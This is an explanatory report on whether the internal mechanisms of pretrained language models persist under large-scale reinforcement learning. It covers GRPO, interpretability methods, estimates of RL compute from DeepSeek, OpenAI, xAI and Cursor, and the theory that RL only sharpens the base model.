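# Will the mechanisms of pretrained language models survive reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining?

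## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers build these models in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts tokens across trillions of tokens of existing text, and after each prediction an optimizer adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The resulting base model continues documents fluently but has not yet been trained to answer questions.

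Everything after that point goes by the name of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first: developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the network to give those responses a high probability. When another model wrote the responses, developers call this distillation. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. Here the model writes its own responses, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, write the two objectives in nearly the same form:

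$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\pi)=\sum_{(x,y)}\log \pi(y\mid x),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}(\pi)=\sum_{x}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $R$ is a reward of 0 or 1. In the SFT objective $y$ comes from a dataset, while in the RL objective it is sampled from the model, so RL can only reinforce responses that the model generates.

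The order of training stages varies in practice. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes two reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 went through a small round of SFT, then RL, then more SFT, then more RL. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from the base model to RL, with no training on human-written or model-written demonstrations in between, so it is the cleaner case for studying what RL does to a network.

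Researchers who study the internals of language models have mostly found that light post-training reuses mechanisms the models learned in pretraining. Most of the models they examined had received little reinforcement learning (RL) compared with their pretraining, and developers now use far more. The question is whether the finding still holds when RL uses as much computation as pretraining, or more.

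### One step of reinforcement learning

Most of the RL at issue is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the outcome and gives the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on post-training, gives the example of finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The model reasons in text and puts its final answer in a box. A short script ignores the reasoning, extracts the boxed number, and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, unit tests check the outcome.

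The standard algorithm for turning these scores into weight changes is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Suppose the model samples eight responses to the primes problem. Each complete response is a rollout. Two of them end in 77 and six don't, so the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. GRPO then gives each rollout $i$ an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

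$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

The two correct rollouts get an advantage of about +1.73 and the six wrong ones about −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, so if a correct response contains a mistake that the model later corrected, the mistake gets the same credit as the correction. The optimizer then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the two correct rollouts more probable and those of the other six less probable, and the process repeats with new problems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps, each with 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total.

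If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing on that step. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes more generally that the spread of rewards within a group drives the update, however many rollouts were wrong. A problem the model never solves therefore can't change the weights directly. It can become solvable later if training on other problems changes the model enough.

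The full objective adds two restraints:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\left(\rho_iA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\right)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

$G$ is the group size, eight in the example. The ratio $\rho_i$ compares the rollout's probability under the current weights with its probability under the slightly older weights that sampled it, and the clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1 in a single update. The last term is the one that matters for persistence, because it penalizes drift from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the network usually taken when RL began. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution over responses is from another, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

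The KL penalty is meant to keep the trained model close to its starting point, but in practice it is often weak. *DeepSeekMath* used a $\beta$ of 0.04. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI used 0.001 and also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, so the reference changed some 25 times during the run. Many implementations set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the penalty, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025). Even a strict penalty would constrain only the output probabilities. Two networks can compute similar outputs in different ways, so a small KL divergence doesn't prove that the internals stayed the same.

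### What a mechanism is, and what could persist

In this report, a mechanism is an internal representation or circuit that causally produces an identifiable part of a model's behavior. One example is addition, which Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) traced most of the way through a network in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three base models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

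A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the token's hidden state or activations, which it updates layer by layer. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single position. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the hidden state for a number lies close to a helix, with one part that grows steadily with the number and several circular parts that repeat every time the number increases by 2, 5, 10 or 100. To compute $a+b$, GPT-J uses a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, to bring the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for $a+b$, much as one adds hours by turning the hand of a clock. Later MLPs convert that helix into a score for each possible answer.

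This pattern counts as a mechanism because intervening on it changes the model's output. The researchers ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's hidden state with the hidden state for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. Inserting only the fitted helix, without the rest of the hidden state, raised it by 7.21. But the helix did worse than a generic statistical summary of the same size on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so number representations probably have more structure than the fit captures. The researchers also cite a rival account, which attributes arithmetic to a collection of heuristics in individual neurons.

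The same example separates three things that people tend to conflate when they ask whether mechanisms survive. The helix is a representation, which is what the network encodes. The heads and MLPs that rotate and read the helix form a circuit, which is how the network computes. Neither determines orchestration, which is when the model adds, stops to check a sum, or abandons one approach and tries another. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, similarly distinguish the operations a reasoning model can perform, such as verifying a result or backtracking, from the heuristics that determine when to use them.

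A model can keep one of these and lose another. Small transformers trained on modular addition learn to place numbers on circles, but researchers have described two different algorithms, Clock and Pizza, in such networks. So finding the old representation after RL wouldn't establish that the old circuit still operates on it. A circuit can also remain in a model that no longer uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, cites work in which fine-tuning hid a base model's capability and simple changes to the model brought it back.

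Orchestration can change a great deal on its own, as an experiment in *Select and Improve* shows. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model arithmetic puzzles in disguised notation. Some asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. During SFT the model saw solutions that worked forward and solutions that worked backward, assigned at random. Afterward it chose between the two strategies at random, and its accuracy was about 80%. RL on longer problems then raised accuracy to 95% or more, mainly because the model started to work forward on the first kind of puzzle and backward on the second. The researchers identified strategies from the written solutions, so the experiment is evidence about behavior and could have missed changes in the underlying circuits.

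### The tools

Later evidence depends on a handful of methods, and each of them supports a different kind of claim.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. Sharkey and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, so the model may never use the information. Probes therefore provide evidence about representations but little about circuits.

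Ablation removes a component or direction and records which behavior breaks. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another, as in the addition experiment. Both methods test what causes a behavior. *Position* (2026), a critique of causal claims in the field, argues that patching rests on assumptions that researchers often leave unstated. One is that the intervention doesn't activate a parallel circuit that is normally inactive. This assumption is especially questionable after heavy RL, since training might leave an old circuit in place while a new one takes over most of its function.

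A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to induce a behavior, or subtract to suppress it. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports vectors that make distilled reasoning models backtrack more often or express less uncertainty. If a vector found in a base model makes that model show a behavior that a reasoning model shows without steering, the base model presumably already had the mechanism for it.

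A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that represents a model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder selects the active features, and its decoder tries to reconstruct the original activations from them. The features often look meaningful to people, but the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as candidates until an intervention confirms that they have an effect. The reconstruction also loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which inserting an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 reduced its text prediction to the level of a model with a tenth of its pretraining compute. They also note that SAEs trained on pretraining text generally lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat text have one. A base model's SAE may likewise lack features for whatever is new in the RL-trained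 model, in which case using it to compare the two will overstate how much stayed the same.

None of these tools handles orchestration well. Interpretability research mostly explains single-token predictions, as Sharkey and colleagues observe, but a decision to backtrack spans hundreds of tokens.

The remaining tool needs no access to the network's insides. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt, pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct, or $1-(1-p)^k$. Since nobody knows $p$, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw $n\ge k$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate

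$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no correct response. Substituting the observed success rate for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$ gives an estimate that is too low on average.

Pass@$k$ measures what a model usually does when $k$ is low and approximates what it can do at all when $k$ is high. In that work, the model solved one programming problem on only 0.5% of attempts, which gives a pass@1 of 0.5%, a pass@100 of about 39%, and nearly certain success within a thousand attempts. Researchers use the gap between pass@$k$ at low and high $k$ to detect distribution sharpening, which means raising the probability of good responses that the base model could already produce. Pure sharpening should raise pass@1 and leave pass@$k$ at high $k$ roughly unchanged.

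### The inference and three views of it

The RL compute share is the compute spent on RL divided by the compute spent on pretraining the same model. The inference in question is that because mechanisms from the base model still do the same work after training in models with a small RL compute share, they will also do so in models with a large share. This assumes that nothing relevant changes as the share grows, and people disagree about that assumption. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new reasoning patterns emerge from RL, but their runs lasted 500 to 1,000 steps and trained only small matrices added to the network, so their result supports the claim about small shares more than its extension to large ones. DeepSeek-AI skipped SFT in DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the hypothesis that unrestricted RL would better bring out novel reasoning.

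On the sharpening view, RL at any scale only makes the base model's better responses more frequent, so the model's mechanisms survive. On the reorganization view, long enough training on outcomes rebuilds the model's computation, because the reward depends on the answer and not on which circuits produced it. On the orchestration view, representations and circuits persist, but RL changes when each is used.

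These views have different consequences for anyone who studies a base model to predict its successors, which Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's open problems. If sharpening is right, careful work on a base model remains valid for the reasoning models trained from it, and researchers can start that work before the RL run begins. If reorganization is right, a probe fitted to the base model may still give confident scores on a successor even though the scores no longer track anything, and researchers would have to redo the analysis after every long run. If orchestration is right, researchers could still learn from the base model which operations a successor can perform, but they would have to study the successor to predict when it performs them.

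## How much reinforcement learning models now receive

At least one developer says its post-training used more compute than pretraining, and another has suggested that its RL reached the scale of pretraining. Hardly any developer publishes what share of its compute goes to RL, so outsiders have to estimate it from token counts, GPU hours and remarks at product launches.

### Counting operations

The standard unit of training compute is a single arithmetic operation. Running a network forward over one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which computes how each weight should change, takes about four more. Pretraining a network with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens therefore takes about $6ND$ operations. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token. For these models, $N$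 counts only the parameters used on each token.

RL costs more per token because the model has to write the text before it can train on it. In the accounting of *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026), generating a token takes about $2N$ operations and training on it takes the usual $6N$, for a total of $8N$. If the run uses a KL penalty, the reference model has to process every rollout as well, which adds another $2N$ according to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). Without the penalty, RL on $T$ rollout tokens gives an RL compute share of

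$$\frac{8NT}{6ND}=\frac{4T}{3D}$$

Regardless of the number of parameters, RL matches the compute of pretraining once the model has trained on three quarters as many rollout tokens as pretraining tokens.

DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek-AI trained both R1 models, makes a useful example. It has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek-AI pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

$$6\times(37\times10^{9})\times(14.8\times10^{12})\approx3.3\times10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

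Each RL token requires $8\times37$ billion, or about $3\times10^{11}$, operations. Matching 10% of pretraining compute would take about 1.1 trillion RL tokens, and parity would take about 11 trillion. If the average rollout is 10,000 tokens long, parity would take 1.1 billion rollouts, roughly 200 times as many as were used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The number of rollouts needed for parity depends heavily on their assumed length. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition, and its May 2025 update used about 23,000, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. At 23,000 tokens per rollout, parity takes about 480 million rollouts. Coding agents can produce rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. At 200,000 tokens each, 55 million rollouts would be enough.

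Academic experiments are far below these numbers. One run in *SFT-then-RL* trained a model of about 7 billion parameters for 50 RL steps, with 1,024 rollouts per step and an average of 4,200 tokens per rollout. That took $1.2\times10^{19}$ operations, half as many as the supervised training before it. Pretraining a model of that size on just one trillion tokens would take $4.2\times10^{22}$, so the RL compute share would be at most about 0.03%. The number of steps doesn't determine the compute, since a step can contain any number of rollouts of any length. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) warns that two runs with equal numbers of RL updates can differ in total compute.

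The $6N$ and $8N$ rules are approximations that undercount the operations in long rollouts, because they leave out most of the attention computation, which grows faster than the length of the text. RL's share of operations can also differ from its share of money or GPU time. Generation uses hardware less efficiently than training does, because the chip spends much of its time moving data from memory, as *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) notes in its cost estimates. If generation is a quarter as efficient as training, each RL token costs as much as $14N$ operations of ordinary training, and a developer that spends 10% as much money on RL as on pretraining performs only about 6% as many operations.

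### Small shares in the first reasoning models

OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in 2024. When it presented o1's successor, o3, it showed a chart of AIME scores against training compute, in which o3 had about ten times as much compute as o1. The presenters didn't say what kind of compute the chart measured. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, argued in its newsletter *Gradient Updates* in 2025 that it was almost certainly RL compute. Epoch AI pointed out that an early version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and that a model with so little total training could hardly have solved AIME problems.

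The chart gives the ratio between two RL runs but not the size of either. Toby Ord points out in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that OpenAI had also removed the numbers from the axis of its original o1 chart. He estimates that RL made up something like 1% of the total training compute of the first reasoning models, and he uses about 10% for o3 as an illustration. SemiAnalysis, in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same base model, GPT-4o. If that is right, OpenAI has a series of models with one base and increasing amounts of RL, which would be ideal for studying whether mechanisms persist, but outsiders can't inspect them.

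DeepSeek-AI disclosed much more about DeepSeek-R1, but estimates of its RL compute still disagree. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Ege Erdil of $6\times10^{23}$ operations and about 2 trillion generated tokens, or about 20% of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. This looks much too high given the step counts that DeepSeek-AI published for R1-Zero. Even if R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts had averaged 32,000 tokens, they would total about 170 billion tokens, for an RL compute share of about 1.5%. R1 had its own RL stages, but they would have had to be more than ten times as large as R1-Zero's for the 20% figure to hold.

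Other reasoning models of the time received even less RL. By Epoch AI's estimates, RL's share was below 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and below 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which received only 90 RL steps. Both still scored well on benchmarks, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra was comparable to o1 and R1. Their developers had first trained them on reasoning generated by stronger models, so a good score is no evidence that a model went through heavy RL.

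### Claims of parity

The first suggestion that RL compute had reached parity with pretraining compute came with xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. xAI said that it had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to The Information's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Ord describes a chart from the launch video in which Grok 4's RL and pretraining compute appeared about equal. If both models had the same amount of pretraining, Grok 3's RL compute would have been about 10% of its pretraining compute. Neither claim, as The Information and Ord report them, includes a count of operations or tokens, and the difference between GPU time and operations could by itself put the true ratio far from parity. In October 2025 Ord judged that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached this level but were probably close.

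*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports a lower figure, a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. It presents this spending as a remedy for open models' underinvestment in post-training. The paper describes more than 1,800 task environments, 85,000 prompts and thousands of steps of RL on the final model. It also says that a weak KL penalty, or none, can work better in domains such as mathematics, so little may have kept the model close to its starting point during part of this training.

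The 10% covers all of post-training, though, and the final model did not receive all of it. DeepSeek-AI first used large-scale RL to train six specialist models from the same base checkpoint, one each for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agentic tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. The specialists then generated training data that was distilled into the final model, which afterwards went through its own RL. If the budget was exactly 10%, went entirely to RL, and was split equally among the six specialists and the final model, each received only about 1.4%. The real split could be very different. But RL on a specialist changes only that specialist's weights, and the final model learns from the specialist's text, so it could learn to produce the same reasoning with different circuits.

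The most explicit claim that RL has reached the scale of pretraining is from Cursor, which built a programming tool and trained its own coding models. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the tool Grok Build that November, as Engadget reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), published on 9 February, says that the company scaled RL 20 times further than for Composer 1 on the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base had. Cursor didn't name the base, so outsiders can't work out either amount, and a base with little pretraining would be easy to surpass. Cursor also didn't define "post-training," but its later summary says that it added continued pretraining only with Composer 2. RL therefore probably accounted for most of Composer 1.5's post-training compute, which makes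 it the best publicly known candidate for a model whose RL compute is near or above 100% of its pretraining compute.

Composer 2 followed in March 2026. It was built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the compute used for the finished model went into this base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor says it contributed 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, which was released in May and built on the same Kimi checkpoint.

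These figures imply that Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base did for Composer 2, and nearly six times as much for Composer 2.5. That training included more than RL. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes continued pretraining on a large body of mostly code, then a short phase of SFT, then RL. Composer 2.5 used the same recipe, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Cursor hasn't said how it divided the compute between the stages. RL would match the compute of the Kimi base if it made up about a third of Cursor's own training for Composer 2, or about 18% for Composer 2.5. Both shares seem plausible, since Cursor calls its RL large-scale, but neither is established.

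### What else is in the recipe

Continued pretraining complicates any comparison between a base model and its successor, because it trains the whole network on next-token prediction and can change mechanisms before RL starts. DeepSeek-V3.2 received 943.7 billion tokens of continued pretraining while adapting to a new form of attention. By the $6ND$ rule, that is about 6% of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3's original pretraining, which is sizable next to a post-training budget of 10%. A researcher who found differences between the two models' circuits couldn't attribute them to RL without examining a checkpoint from just before RL.

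The boundary between RL and supervised training has also become less clear within the RL stage. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) describes inserting a short hint into a rollout at the point where the model made a mistake, for example a list of the available tools when it had called one that didn't exist. Training then moves the model's token probabilities without the hint toward its probabilities with the hint. This self-distillation gives feedback on particular tokens, while the ordinary reward scores the whole rollout, but the compute for both is counted as RL.

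### Epoch AI's projection and what followed

In its 2025 article, Epoch AI reasoned that tenfold increases every few months, like the one from o1 to o3, couldn't go on for long. The largest training runs then used more than $10^{26}$ operations in total, and Epoch AI thought RL runs were probably within a factor of 1,000 of that. RL would catch up within a year or so, and its growth would then have to slow to that of training compute as a whole, about fourfold per year, because each further tenfold increase would add far more to the total. Ord calculates that a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by about 9% when RL is 1% of pretraining, but multiplies it by 5.5 when the two are equal.

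Events have broadly fit this timing, but they test it only loosely. Epoch AI was projecting when RL would reach the scale of the largest training runs anywhere, whereas the RL compute share compares RL with the pretraining of one model. Grok 4 may have met both standards within months. Composer 1.5 met or nearly met the second, but its absolute scale is unknown, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was still near 10% at the end of 2025. Cursor provides slight evidence of the predicted slowdown. Its 20-fold increase for Composer 1.5 was followed by what co-founder Aman Sanger called "a 4x scale-up" for Composer 2, but this is one company, and it changed base models in between. In 2026, Epoch AI still called the data on RL scaling thin and thought that RL had probably become considerably more compute-efficient since o1 and o3, which would let a developer get the same gains from a smaller share.

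### Which models researchers can open

To test directly whether mechanisms persist, researchers need a model's weights from before and after RL. DeepSeek-AI has published the weights of DeepSeek-V3's base model, R1-Zero and R1. The base model and R1-Zero are the cleanest large pair because R1-Zero had no SFT, but its RL compute share was probably only around 1%. DeepSeek-AI has also published DeepSeek-V3.2 and base weights from the same series, but V3.2 was trained on the specialists' data between the base and the final RL.

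For the models with the largest claimed shares of RL, the checkpoint from before RL, the one from after it, or both are not public. OpenAI and xAI released o1, o3 and Grok 4 as services, without weights. Cursor has kept the weights of its Composer models private and never named the base of Composer 1.5. Composer 2 and 2.5 start from a public checkpoint, Kimi K2.5. In Cursor's own test, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% on the agentic coding benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual before Cursor trained it, so Moonshot AI had presumably already post-trained it. Researchers outside these companies therefore have no pair of checkpoints that isolates the effect of RL at close to the scale of pretraining.

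## The case that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model

Without such a pair of checkpoints, claims about RL at the scale of pretraining have to rely on theory. Proponents of the sharpening view argue that because RLVR rewards only responses the model writes itself, the model must already have done occasionally whatever it ends up doing reliably. On this view, RL makes the abilities learned in pretraining more reliable. This would also explain why base models often catch up with their RL-trained successors when both get many attempts at each problem.

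### The exact optimum

The RL objective has an exact solution if we idealize a little. Take a single prompt, ignore the clipping, and suppose that training could set the probability of every response freely. The objective is then

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[R(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, here the base model, and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Now multiply each response's reference probability by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ and divide by the total, $Z$, so that the results sum to 1:

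$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Rearranging this gives $R(y)=\beta\log Z+\beta\log\left(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right)$. If we substitute that into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

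In this solution RL just reweights the base model's responses. With a reward of 0 or 1, every correct response gets the same boost, so their relative frequencies don't change. If the base model reached the right answer by algebra twice as often as by trial and error, so does the trained model. The odds of success rise by a fixed factor:

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the success rate before training and $p^*$ the rate after it. At $\beta=0.1$ the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

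| Success rate before RL | After RL, β = 0.1 | After RL, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | nearly 100% |

The difference arises because raising a success rate from $p$ to 1 requires a KL divergence of $\ln(1/p)$, which is about 20.7 when $p$ is one in a billion. The penalty is $\beta$ times this divergence, so it would be 2.07 at $\beta=0.1$, which is more than the reward of 1, but only 0.207 at $\beta=0.01$.

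Resetting the reference model weakens the penalty in the same way. If a run reaches its optimum at $\beta=0.1$ and the developer then makes the trained model the new reference, the next round multiplies the odds by another $e^{10}$. Ten rounds multiply them by $e^{100}$, the same as one round at $\beta=0.01$. GRPO rescales its rewards, so the formula applies only loosely, but at DeepSeek-R1-Zero's $\beta$ of 0.001, even one round would allow a factor of about $10^{434}$. If $\beta$ is zero, the formula no longer applies, and any distribution over correct responses is optimal.

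So the exact theory lets RL raise any response of nonzero probability to near certainty. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that every response has nonzero probability, because the function that turns a network's scores into token probabilities never outputs exactly zero. The claim that RL can't produce what the base model couldn't is therefore true in theory but doesn't rule out any response.

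### Sampling sets the practical limit

If a model answers a question correctly once in a billion attempts, a million rollouts will produce 0.001 correct responses on average, so training would almost never have one to reinforce. Wu and colleagues therefore replace the theoretical set of possible responses with what they call empirical support, the questions on which a model has at least one verified success in a fixed number of attempts.

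In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested this limit in three small language models on synthetic tasks that require combining several elementary skills. Some checkpoints could perform every skill reliably, but RL failed to improve them because the reward depends on a complete solution and they never produced one during training. After modest supervised training on combinations of skills, complete solutions began to appear and RL improved performance substantially.

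How many samples does sharpening need? Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, studied a case with no external feedback, where the reward for a response is its log-probability under the base model. The optimum above then becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

As $\beta$ falls, nearly all the probability moves to the base model's single likeliest response, $y^*(x)$. The difficulty is finding it, which they measure with a coverage coefficient:

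$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

$C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is the average number of samples the base model needs to produce its likeliest response once. Huang and colleagues prove that, for the hardest families of models, any method that only samples responses and uses their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows at least roughly in proportion to $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$. Sampling many responses per prompt and fine-tuning on the likeliest comes close to this bound.

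But the same paper proves that RL can sometimes do better. If responses share structure, an algorithm that explores deliberately can use the responses it has seen to learn about others. For a simple class of models, in which $d$ known features determine the probability of each response, the number of samples required grows only polynomially with $d$, even where $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ grows exponentially. This undercuts any general claim that RL is limited to what the base model samples. The result may not help ordinary RLVR much, since the algorithm in the proof uses an exploration bonus that GRPO lacks, and transformers are far from this simple class.

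The setting also differs from RLVR, in which a program checks the answers. The model's most likely response may be incorrect, and the program supplies information that the model's own probabilities don't contain. In both settings, though, a learner has to encounter good responses, or something informative about them, before it can favor them.

### Why pretraining leaves something to sharpen

The sharpening view also needs a reason to expect that base models already give good responses a usable probability. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, offer one. They define a coverage profile, which compares the model $\hat\pi$ with the distribution $\pi_D$ that its training data came from:

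$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

Despite the name, a low value is good, because it means the model gives few responses less than about $1/N$ of their probability in the data. Suppose a certain proof makes up 20% of the responses to a prompt in the data, and the model writes it 0.01% of the time. The ratio is 2,000, so the proof counts as missed at $N=1{,}000$ but covered at $N=10{,}000$.

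Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for the success of best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. They also prove, as their main theorem, that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage. Each training response that the model makes at least $N$ times too unlikely adds at least $\log N$ to its loss relative to the true distribution, so a model that does this to many responses can't be the best fit to the data. The bound also improves as $N$ grows and, unlike standard bounds on prediction loss, doesn't depend explicitly on response length. Sampling can therefore still find long solutions even when the model's loss over the whole sequence is high.

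This theorem assumes that the model class can represent the data distribution exactly. Applying it to solving tasks also assumes that the data contain good responses, so it gives no guarantee for problems unlike anything in the pretraining text. Lower prediction loss doesn't guarantee better coverage either. In the researchers' experiments on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse while KL divergence from the data kept falling. They also say that the minimal conditions for RL, as opposed to best-of-$N$, are unclear.

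### Sampling from a sharpened base model

If RL only sharpens, the base model should be able to reach similar performance without further training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this by sampling from the power distribution $p^\alpha$, obtained by raising the base model's probability for each complete response to a power $\alpha$ and renormalizing. This is also Huang and colleagues' optimum when the reward is the model's own log-probability. Karan and Du used $\alpha=4$, which corresponds to $\beta=1/3$.

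Power sampling sharpens the distribution over complete responses, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens each next-token choice separately. In a variant of Karan and Du's example with $\alpha=2$, one opening token leads to a single continuation with an overall probability of 0.44, and another leads to two continuations of 0.28 each. Low-temperature sampling weights the openings by $0.44^2=0.19$ and $(0.28+0.28)^2=0.31$, so it favors the second. The power distribution weights them by $0.44^2=0.19$ and $0.28^2+0.28^2=0.16$, so it favors the first, which leads to the most likely complete response.

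Nobody can compute $p^\alpha$ exactly over all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their sampler extends a draft by 192 tokens at a time. After each extension, it picks a random position and rewrites everything from there on. It accepts or rejects the rewrite based on the probabilities the base model assigns to the two versions, with a correction for how it proposed them. It makes ten such attempts per extension and doesn't use an answer checker.

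They compared the results with a GRPO-trained version of the same model. The table gives single-attempt accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized for mathematics, on competition problems (MATH500), short programming problems (HumanEval) and multiple-choice science questions (GPQA).

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
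| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling from the base model recovered 25 of the 29 points that GRPO gained, and low-temperature sampling alone recovered 19. Much of the gain therefore did not require changing the model's weights. GRPO's responses were also concentrated among those that were already most likely under the base model, as expected if reinforcement learning only sharpens it.

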